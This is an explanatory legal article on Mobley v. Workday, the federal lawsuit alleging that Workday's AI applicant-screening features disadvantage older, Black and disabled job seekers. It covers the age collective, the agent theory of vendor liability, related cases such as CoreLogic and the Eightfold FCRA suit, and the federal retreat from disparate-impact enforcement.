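# Mobley v. Workday: liability for AI hiring tools and the audits meant to test them

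## The lawsuit and where it stands

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is a federal lawsuit over software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley filed it on 21 February 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He sued Workday, which makes and runs the software, not the employers that rejected him. He claims that artificial intelligence in Workday's recruiting software disadvantages applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies the claims. The case is before Judge Rita F. Lin and has not reached trial, and no court has found that the software discriminates.

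Workday sells personnel and finance software. More than 11,500 organisations use it, according to company filings that the news site Bot Mutiny summarised in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Its recruiting product collects applications through employers' own websites and helps employers process them. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say it handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, as BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

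### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He lost an IT job in 2017, according to Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. He alleges that he has since applied for more than 100 positions at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. The law firm Cooley summarizes the complaint in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Each application showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which suggests both his race and his age. He also says he had to take Workday-branded assessments and personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse.

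Some of Mobley's rejections came quickly. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* describes one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another was for work he was already doing as a contractor for the same company. In July 2024 Judge Lin held that the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that an algorithm was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

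In its 2025 brief against certification, Workday pointed out that an employer can, without using AI, set a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone unwilling to relocate, and have the software send the rejection email at once. A rejection in the middle of the night is therefore good evidence of automation, but much weaker evidence of what kind of automation it was or whose it was.

Mobley argues that Workday is liable through its relationship with its customers, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes. He does not claim that Workday was his employer or might have become one. Under this agent theory, Workday is directly liable for discrimination because employers made it their agent by handing it part of their hiring. Judge Lin let the theory go forward in July 2024. It also fits the facts he pleads. One rejection proves very little, since most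 applicants for any job are rejected. A hundred rejections across many industries look more like a pattern, and Mobley alleges that those employers had Workday's software in common.

### The three features

The dispute now concerns three features, which customers switch on and configure for themselves.

Candidate Skills Match is part of Workday's own recruiting product. It extracts skills from the job posting and from the applicant's materials, measures how much the two sets overlap, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score".

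Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued. Spotlight also rates an application against a vacancy, but it draws on more than skills. According to PPC Land's account of a joint letter from the parties, it considers the job's title, description and location, and the candidate's location, years of experience, education level and major. Fetch finds existing employees and previously unsuccessful candidates who might fit a different opening. If Fetch were biased, the likely harm would be that an older applicant is left off a recruiter's list and never learns of it.

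The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the tools favour people who resemble those already hired. Workday disputes this, saying that its AI compares listed qualifications with those the employer asked for, that nobody trained it to use or identify race, age or disability, and that every application remains open to human review. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* takes its title from the company's denial. But a tool that leaves age out can still sort by it if it gives weight to something that goes with age, such as a long career or an old degree. The legal theory left in the case covers this kind of indirect sorting.

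### Disparate impact

Mobley sued under four federal laws: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over; the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers disability; and Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era ban on race discrimination in contracts. In 2024 he added a claim under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin dismissed the whole first complaint in January 2024 because it alleged too few facts, but allowed Mobley to amend it; in July 2024 she dismissed the claims of disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, and kept those of disparate impact.

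Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a neutral practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A Title VII case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice, shows that a protected group does significantly worse under it, and shows that the practice causes the difference.
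2. The employer may then justify the practice by proving that it is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The ADA has a comparable rule for tests and standards that screen out disabled people. The ADEA gives employers a broader defence. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer can defend a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age, even if the practice isn't necessary and a less discriminatory alternative exists. But the Supreme Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) that the employer must prove the factor was reasonable.

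The age claim has advanced furthest in *Mobley*, but it is also the easiest to defend against. Suppose a tool marked down everyone whose last qualification was more than fifteen years old, and older applicants did worse as a result. If Title VII's test applied to age, the employer would have to show that the rule met a need of the job, and would still lose if a short skills test worked as well and did less harm. Under the ADEA, the employer could win by proving that it was reasonable to look for recent training.

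### The age collective

A large group can bring these claims together in two ways. A class action under Rule 23 of the federal rules binds all class members except those who are allowed to opt out and do so. The ADEA instead provides for a collective action, which each person must choose to join. Courts in California usually certify a collective in two stages. In the first, preliminary stage, the court decides only whether potential members should receive notice of the suit. In the second, after the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the court to decertify the collective, which would require its members to sue individually.

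On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a collective in Mobley (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and did not get an "employment recommendation". Under Judge Lin's working definition, applicants did not get one if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result fell short of a recommendation to hire, and either that result reached the employer or Workday rejected them automatically. She left the parties to settle which scores fall short, including whether any score below "strong" does.

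Members of a collective must be "similarly situated". Mobley argued that they were because all of them had faced one "unified policy", Workday's AI recommendation system, and Judge Lin agreed. She reasoned that the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40 has the same answer for every member, however different their careers.

Workday raised three objections to the collective. It said the collective had no members because Workday doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin replied that a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as a denied recommendation. Workday also said there was no uniform policy because each employer chooses whether to use the AI. Lin answered that the collective's definition already excludes applicants whom an employer screened purely by its own criteria. Finally, Workday objected that the effect could vary between employers. Lin said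 this didn't matter at that stage and cited a sex discrimination case against Costco, in which the court accepted a nationwide analysis although some regions showed no disparity.

Workday's last objection was that some of the people who had joined Mobley lacked the minimum qualifications for certain jobs, had left signs of their age off their applications, or had received interviews and offers. Judge Lin held that a disparate-impact plaintiff does not have to prove that he was qualified, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still matter when the court decides who is owed money.

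Judge Lin reached these conclusions on very little evidence, as the procedure allows. The Ninth Circuit, the regional appeals court, describes the first-stage standard as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and a judge can apply it largely from the complaint and a few declarations. Workday wanted a stricter standard because the parties had already begun exchanging evidence. Judge Lin refused, partly because a standard that became stricter as more evidence was exchanged would reward parties for withholding it. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) fairly called the standard a "low bar".

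Workday argued that the collective was too big to notify, stating that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period. The figure, the best-known in the case, counts applications, of which one person may send hundreds, and includes those to employers that never turned the AI on. It therefore does not show how many people the AI marked down. Judge Lin observed that it also did not account for the limits in her definition of the collective.

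On 29 July 2025 Judge Lin widened the collective to include applicants whom HiredScore's Spotlight or Fetch features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Workday had argued that HiredScore was "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", HR Dive reported. Judge Lin treated the features as part of Workday's job application platform and put off considering any differences between the algorithms until the decertification stage. The unified policy now covers tools that two companies built separately, and a disparity in one tool would not by itself prove a disparity in the others.

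### The motions now pending

Under the District Court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants who wanted to join the collective listed the employers they had applied to, and an outside administrator checked the names against a list of Workday customers that had used the AI features. Anyone with a match could join without proving that the AI had scored them. The parties would then ask those employers what the AI had reported about each person, and at the final certification stage the plaintiffs would have to show that the AI had not recommended them.

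In this second round of fact-finding, the plaintiffs' motion for class certification was due on 16 January 2026. A week before, their lawyers asked for six more months, blaming late and incomplete documents from Workday. In the District Court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin cancelled the deadline but wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had sent no subpoenas to outside parties, although they had received a customer list in October. The lawyers disputed the criticism and said that the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the retirees' group AARP, was among those in talks to join them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

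Over the following months, the court allowed the age and California claims to proceed and held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to the case summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs filed for class certification on 14 September 2026. The proposed classes are based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny. Rule 23 requires more than the preliminary stage of the collective action did. The plaintiffs need evidence that common questions exist, and a class seeking damages normally has to show that those questions outweigh the individual ones. Judge Lin has not certified any class, although ITPro reported earlier in the year that a class action would be heard in court.

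Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by opposing class certification and asking the court to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened applications from the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained from Workday contained no age information, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

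Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' own declarations weaken their case, because they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the declarations cannot separate the effect of the AI from the ordinary odds of a job search. They also cannot show that the AI had no effect, since applicants' recollections cannot replace records of who applied, what score each person received and who advanced. The court has not ruled on Workday's arguments.

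Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Decertification would leave each of the 15,000 people to sue alone, and few could pay for the statistical work needed to bring a disparate-impact claim over a single lost job.

The judge has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate. When she refused to dismiss claims, she assumed the facts in the complaint were true and asked whether the law would then offer a remedy. When she certified the collective, she asked whether its members' claims were similar enough to justify sending notice. The March hearing is about whether applicants may sue as a group. Even if the plaintiffs win both motions, they will have to prove that the software produces a disparity.

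## Whether the vendor or the employer is responsible

Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA forbid discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and none of them mentions software companies. Mobley therefore has to fit Workday into a category the statutes name. His first complaint failed partly because Judge Lin could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging, according to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

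Mobley's amended complaint argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of employers, or an indirect employer. On 12 July 2024, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to proceed only on the agent theory (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Cooley described this as the first court decision on whether developers of hiring software can be independently liable for discrimination.

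### What became of each theory

These statutes define an employment agency as one that regularly "procures" employees for employers, which Judge Lin took to mean finding candidates. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and reached Workday's software only when he clicked through to apply. She reasoned that screening applicants does not count as finding them, and dismissed the employment agency theory without leave to amend.

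An indirect employer is one that has some peculiar control over a worker's relationship with their direct employer and interferes with that relationship in a discriminatory way. Judge Lin did not decide whether Workday fits this definition, because the agent theory was enough to let the federal claims proceed. The plaintiffs later argued that Workday is also an employer in the ordinary sense, because it screens its own job applicants with the same tools. Judge Lin struck that argument in June 2026 because they had not asked permission to add it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

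The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, supported Mobley in a brief filed on 9 April 2024. The EEOC (2024) argued that he had plausibly alleged all three theories, but took no position on whether his allegations were true. It put the most emphasis on the theory that failed, that Workday acted as an employment agency. It argued that Workday's tools perform "precisely the same screening and referral functions" as traditional employment agencies (quoted in Government Executive's *EEOC says HR software company Workday should face bias claims in lawsuit*, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency* described the brief as apparently the agency's first on bias in AI, and *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, called the agency's position on vendors novel.

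### How the court reached the agent theory

Judge Lin started from the text of the three statutes, which all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so their bans on discrimination by employers also cover employers' agents. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had already held outside companies liable on this basis when an employer gave them a task that employers traditionally do, such as hiring, firing or running a benefits plan.

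At the hearing, Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but does not make the agents themselves liable. Otherwise, it said, Congress would have had no reason to list employment agencies separately. Judge Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late, but she addressed it anyway. She reasoned that employment agencies find candidates and can be liable for refusing to refer them. An employer's agent may do something else, such as rejecting applicants, so a company can be either one without being the other.

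Workday's best precedent was *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents under Title VII or the ADEA. The court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers to protect those with limited resources, so it could hardly have meant to expose individual employees to liability. It also reasoned that suing the supervisor added little, since an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will soon stop it. Judge Lin found that neither reason applies to Workday, which is a large company and, on the facts alleged, not under its customers' tight control.

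She also tested Workday's reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The example shows a gap in liability for disparate treatment, but only the disparate-impact claims survived the order, and an applicant could bring one of those against an employer that knew nothing. For those claims the problem is practical, because each employer sees only its own applicants and someone like Mobley would have to sue a hundred employers.

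Judge Lin next considered whether employers had in fact handed any hiring decisions over to Workday. Mobley alleged that they had let its software reject some candidates and advance others. He quoted Workday's own website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and pointed to the overnight rejections. Judge Lin found the allegation plausible. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that the holding depended heavily on the degree of automation alleged, which makes it vulnerable if the evidence shows less automation.

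Finally, Judge Lin held that it doesn't matter whether the employer delegates to a person or to a program. Under the older cases, liability depends on what function the employer delegated, not how the agent performs it. In *Spirt* (1982), the Second Circuit held a benefits administrator liable under Title VII for using mortality tables that gave women smaller pensions. Under Workday's argument, she wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

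A software company does not become an agent just because employers use its product in hiring. An employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40 has made the decision itself, as has one that sends a rejection through an email program. According to Mobley, Workday's software is different because it helps decide who should advance.

The California claim shows the theory's effect most clearly. In 2024 Mobley pleaded that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination by its customers. Judge Lin dismissed that claim because he had not identified any employer that discriminated, or shown that Workday knew about it. The plaintiffs then claimed that Workday was itself liable as an agent, and in June 2026 she let that claim proceed. Maatman and colleagues explain that she followed the California Supreme Court's ruling in *Raines* (2023), under which an agent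 is liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants no longer have to prove a separate case against each employer first.

### Whether an employer controls the tool

Workday argues that its customers configure the tools and make every hiring decision. After the June ruling, the company said that its AI recruiting products do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If the evidence supports this, Workday's role is much closer to that of a company that makes spreadsheet software.

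Judge Lin did not set out what makes someone an agent in general. The legal scholar Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, tries to fill that in from the common law, the body of rules that judges have built up through their decisions. Congress never defined "agent", and the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden* (1992) that such terms normally keep their common-law meaning. Chang takes that meaning from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the field. It has four elements:

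1. The principal, here the employer, shows that it wants the agent to act for it.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
4. The agent agrees, or simply does the work.

An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads its vacancies has shown that it wants Workday to act for it. Workday then performs the screening, which serves the employer's purposes. None of this depends on the EEOC's views, so Chang argues that the theory that Workday is the employer's agent still holds, even though the EEOC has changed course and courts no longer defer to federal agencies.

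Control is the difficult element. An employer can't read a vendor's proprietary scoring rules or watch them operate. The objection is that a vendor whose work the employer can neither direct nor monitor looks like an independent contractor, and so falls outside the statutes. Chang replies that the test in the *Restatement* is whether the principal has a right of control, even if it doesn't use that right. The *Restatement* also allows for agents whose professional judgement the principal has no right to dictate. A client who can't follow a lawyer's reasoning can still instruct or dismiss the lawyer. Similarly, an employer can end the vendor's contract, reconfigure or disable a feature, audit its results and override it in a particular case.

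This deals well with the point about inspection. The list of powers is less convincing, because nearly any customer can cancel nearly any contract, and that does not make the supplier an agent. The powers to reconfigure and override matter more because they resemble the *Restatement*'s requirement that a principal be able to give further instructions once the work has begun.

Workday's account of its customers' role therefore only partly helps its defense. If employers freely configure and override the tools, they may not have delegated any decision to Workday, but they have the control that agency requires. The plaintiffs must show that Workday was independent enough to make decisions, the same ground on which Judge Lin distinguished *Miller*, and still subject to some control by the employer. An outside recruiter who draws up a shortlist to an employer's brief can meet both conditions,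 and the plaintiffs will need evidence that Workday's software worked in much the same way.

### A score that a recruiter may ignore

Most of the argument will probably be over tools that rate applicants but leave the decision to reject them to a recruiter. Chang would decide whether the vendor is an agent by looking at how recruiters use the rating. If they treat it as one consideration among several, the vendor is not an agent. The vendor is an agent if recruiters could depart from the rating but almost never do, because it then carries the same weight as an automatic rejection.

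Suppose 600 people apply for a job, the software rates 40 of them "strong", and the recruiter opens only those 40 files. The other 560 have lost their chance without anyone reading their applications, even though the software rejected nobody. The employer has delegated the first round of screening, whatever its contract says about final decisions. Under the *Restatement*, the employer's power to open the other files counts as control even if it never uses it, so the vendor meets both parts of the test.

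Now suppose the recruiter reads all 600 files, forms a view of each, and interviews the same 40. The recruiter agrees with the software just as often, but here the recruiter made the decisions. A low override rate therefore can't prove rubber-stamping. The plaintiffs would need to know which files recruiters opened and whether they saw the score first. Chang suggests that a complaint could also rely on a vendor's advertising about time saved. That is reasonable at the start of a case, but the advertising shows only what the vendor promised. Making agency depend on recruiters' habits would also be awkward, because Workday could then be the agent of one customer but not of another that uses the same feature.

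Chang adds that a recruiter's final say should not break the link between a biased score and a rejection. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable for a biased supervisor's reports even though someone else decided to fire the employee, which lawyers call the "cat's paw" theory. A tenant-screening company has since defeated a claim based on this theory.

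### The CoreLogic ruling

The strongest comparison on Workday's side is a housing case. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, to move in with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. Months later Arroyo learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge, which was later withdrawn. She sued CoreLogic, arguing that such screening has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

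CoreLogic won after a ten-day trial and again on appeal in February 2026, in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The appeals court corrected the trial judge on whether vendors are exempt, holding that the Fair Housing Act excludes no class of defendant. This agrees with the federal government's 2023 argument that a tenant screener can be liable, as reported in Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. Arroyo lost on causation. She had to show a direct relation between CoreLogic's conduct and the refusal, and the court found that WinnResidential's own choices came between the two.

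CrimSAFE searched a database for criminal records that matched criteria set by the landlord: the type of offence, how serious it was, whether it had led to a conviction, and how far back to look, which could be up to 99 years for convictions. The landlord also decided which of its staff could see the full record, what message went with the report, and whether to accept the tenant. In its default message, CoreLogic told landlords to check that the records applied to the applicant and then follow their own policies.

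Arroyo's lawyers tried the cat's paw theory, and the court rejected it because WinnResidential was not a "mere conduit" for anyone else's policy. Some of the facts did favor Arroyo. CrimSAFE's report included a "lease decision", and the leasing agent, who could not see the underlying record, told Arroyo that her son had been refused. WinnResidential had said in the litigation that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. But WinnResidential had chosen the rule that the agent applied, and it had also decided to hide the details from the agent.

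*CoreLogic* does not bind a court in California, but it can help Workday. Even if Workday is an employer's agent, the plaintiffs must still prove causation, so Workday could lose on agency and still win by showing that its customers' choices caused any disparity. This defence fits Candidate Skills Match best, because that feature works from a job posting the employer writes.

The analogy to CoreLogic is weaker when the vendor supplies the criteria. CoreLogic retrieved records that a landlord had asked for, whereas the *Mobley* plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools add a preference that they learned from biased data and that no employer requested. If the plaintiffs prove this, the policy originated with Workday.

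The two areas of law also describe the harm differently. The Second Circuit did not consider making housing harder to get sufficient for liability, which stops at the first step after the defendant's conduct. Title VII forbids classifying applicants in ways that "tend to deprive" them of opportunities, and Judge Lin has already identified the injury as having to compete on unequal terms. On that view, a biased score harms the applicant as soon as the recruiter sees it, and the claim does not require a later rejection. A court could still disagree, especially if recruiters turn out to have ignored the scores. The Second Circuit decided *CoreLogic* on a trial record, but there are no comparable findings yet about how Workday's customers use its tools.

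### Suing under credit-reporting law instead

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, tried to avoid these problems by suing Eightfold AI, another hiring-software vendor, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and related California laws. The 1970 act regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026) alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources, including social media, and scores them from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success.

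The Act defines a "consumer report" broadly to include information on someone's character or personal characteristics that an employer will use in hiring. A company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others is a "consumer reporting agency". If Eightfold is one, it must give applicants certain disclosures and a way to see and correct what it reports. These duties fall on it directly, whether or not an employer delegated anything to it.

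The plaintiffs also don't have to prove bias. The National Law Review notes that the Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which add up quickly in a class action. That may explain the choice of statute better than Chang's suggestion that Eightfold only makes recommendations and so was a weaker target for the agent theory. The complaint alleges that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications, and Chang's own test would treat that kind of reliance as delegation.

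Eightfold denies the allegations. After the case went to federal court, the company moved to dismiss it in April 2026, describing itself as a maker of software for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July reply, Eightfold added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Much therefore depends on where the data come from. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the Act, said in guidance that a company could be covered if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

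The FCRA theory would suit a tool that collects outside data better than one that compares a CV with a job posting. It also offers a different remedy. An applicant who wins gets money and a chance to correct mistakes, but a score based on accurate information can still put older people at a disadvantage.

### What employers still owe

Employers can be liable even if a vendor is also liable under one of these theories. Judge Lin quoted the Supreme Court's warning in *Manhart* (1978) that an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to someone else. An applicant who can show that an employer's screening has a disparate impact may sue that employer, and the employer can't defend itself by arguing that a vendor did the scoring or that it didn't understand the scoring. If the court in *Kistler* treats the scores as consumer reports, employers will have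 further duties. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* lists giving applicants a separate written disclosure, getting their written permission, and notifying them before rejecting them.

Employers and vendors can decide by contract which of them bears the cost. They usually do this with an indemnity, a promise by one party to reimburse the other for certain losses. Chang regards this as the answer to the complaint that liability would cripple the software industry, and says that Workday already negotiates such terms with its customers, but doesn't say what the terms are. Either party can give the indemnity, and a large vendor may be able to insist that its customers indemnify it.

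A vendor's promise to cover an employer's losses does not reduce what applicants can recover, because they are not parties to that contract. Suppose a court orders an employer to pay applicants $2 million and the vendor has promised to cover up to $500,000. The employer owes the applicants the full amount and must then recover what it can from the vendor. If the vendor disputes the claim or has gone out of business, the loss stays with the employer.

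A right to audit the tool is more useful to an employer before anyone sues, because the employer can then find a disparity and switch the feature off. It also helps later, when the employer has to justify a screening method it did not design. Vendors have a reason to hesitate to grant this right, because according to Chang, a customer's power to audit and override the software is part of what makes the vendor the customer's agent.

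## Disparate-impact claims after the federal retreat, and the state laws

Every claim left in *Mobley* depends on disparate impact, and since January 2025 the federal government has been trying to stop using that theory. The plaintiffs have lost the EEOC's help, but the statutes they sue under have not changed.

### What the federal agencies stopped doing

On 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, as Chang recounts. The 2023 guidance explained that the ordinary test for disparate impact applies when an employer uses an algorithm to select people. The agency had cited the guidance when it backed Mobley in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law.

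In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, Trump made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts". He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the laws that provide for it, including Title VII. He argued that the theory pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits, as Law360 reported in *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

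The order also required the EEOC to review its pending investigations. In September 2025 the agency instructed its staff in a memorandum to close every investigation of a disparate-impact claim, according to Maatman and colleagues. The office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democrat, says the change covers charges that allege disparate impact alone, so a worker who also alleged intentional discrimination could presumably keep an investigation open.

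One of the closed files belonged to Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. She sued the EEOC for dropping her case, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the suit in November 2025. He held that she had no standing to challenge the agency's choice of cases and noted that she could sue Amazon herself. He did not decide whether the memorandum was lawful.

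The EEOC could do little by formal vote for most of 2025, because Trump had fired two of its commissioners and left it without a quorum until October. It has since begun to remove its written rules. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). In that guidance, the EEOC had warned employers that a blanket ban on hiring people with records could have a disparate impact by race.

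The EEOC is seeking to make a larger change by rescinding the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines, in force since 1978, tell employers how to show that a test with an unequal effect is still related to the job. The agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that the agency had not yet issued one.

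The commission has also voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, an annual count of workers by race, sex and type of job that large employers must file. Commissioner Kotagal objected that people need such data to analyse disparate impact, according to Seyfarth. The reports do not record age, so losing them would harm race and sex claims more than age claims like the one that has advanced furthest in *Mobley*.

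Seyfarth notes that the EEOC had not sued any employer over its use of AI even before the executive order, so the federal retreat did not end any such lawsuits. The agency filed about 97 lawsuits of all kinds on the merits in the year to September 2026, which Littler (2026), another law firm, calls similar to the year before. Applicants have, however, lost the agency's investigations, in which it can demand an employer's hiring records before anyone has sued. The agency is also unlikely to file another brief like the one it filed for Mobley, since its enforcement plan sets priorities through 2029 and, as HR Dive (2026) reports, its leadership rejects disparate-impact liability.

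### What private plaintiffs can still do

Title VII's disparate-impact rule is in the statute, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), so a president can't repeal it by executive order. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Chang notes that this change does not affect claims against private employers under Title VII.

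Individuals can therefore still sue. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they don't need the agency to agree with them. When the agency closes a Title VII charge, it issues a notice of the right to sue, and the worker then has 90 days to do so. Under the ADEA, a worker can sue 60 days after filing the charge, with or without a notice. Because individuals can still sue, Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise them to keep auditing their hiring for unequal effects.

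For most rejected applicants, the right to sue is a poor substitute for a federal investigation. An applicant suing alone has no hiring records and little time to find a lawyer. A group case can spread the cost of suing, so *Mobley* has mattered more as federal agencies have withdrawn.

Some judges still oppose disparate-impact liability. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Scalia wrote that the Supreme Court would one day have to decide whether such liability is consistent with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Trump raises a similar objection, and both concern race. The objection is harder to make against an age claim because the Constitution restricts government classifications by age much less strictly than those by race.

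### Whether the age law protects applicants

In January 2026, Workday challenged the age claim on statutory grounds, arguing that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. If that is right, the age claim fails even if the software disadvantages older applicants.

The dispute is over whether one sentence in the ADEA protects job applicants. It forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of employment opportunities, or would "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee", because of age. Workday relied on decisions by the full Eleventh Circuit in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and the full Seventh Circuit in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Both courts reasoned from the word "otherwise" that everyone the sentence protects must already have "status as an employee". They also pointed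 to a nearly identical provision on labour unions, which does mention applicants. It also helps Workday that Congress added applicants to the matching sentence of Title VII in 1972 but never made the same change to the ADEA.

*Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), decided by another judge in the same California district court, reached the opposite conclusion. The judge emphasised the phrase "any individual", which is broader than the word "employee" that Congress used elsewhere in the Act. The judge also relied on *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court interpreted the same wording in Title VII before the 1972 change, and found nothing in that opinion to suggest that applicants were excluded.

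AARP (2026) and its foundation defended *Rabin* in a brief filed on 12 February. They argued that if the sentence covered only employees, the word "individual" would be superfluous. They added that in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997) the Supreme Court had read "employees" in Title VII to include people who are not current employees. AARP has a stake in the question because its foundation was co-counsel for the plaintiffs in *Kleber* and in *Rabin*, which settled for nearly $12 million.

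The text alone doesn't settle whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Act. A court can read "any individual" as any one of the employees whom the employer has classified, and that reading doesn't make the word "individual" superfluous. But under Workday's reading, if a company gave the same test to a 55-year-old employee seeking promotion and a 55-year-old outsider applying for the same post, only the employee could challenge the test's unequal effect. That result is odd, because the Act's stated aims include ending arbitrary age discrimination in employment.

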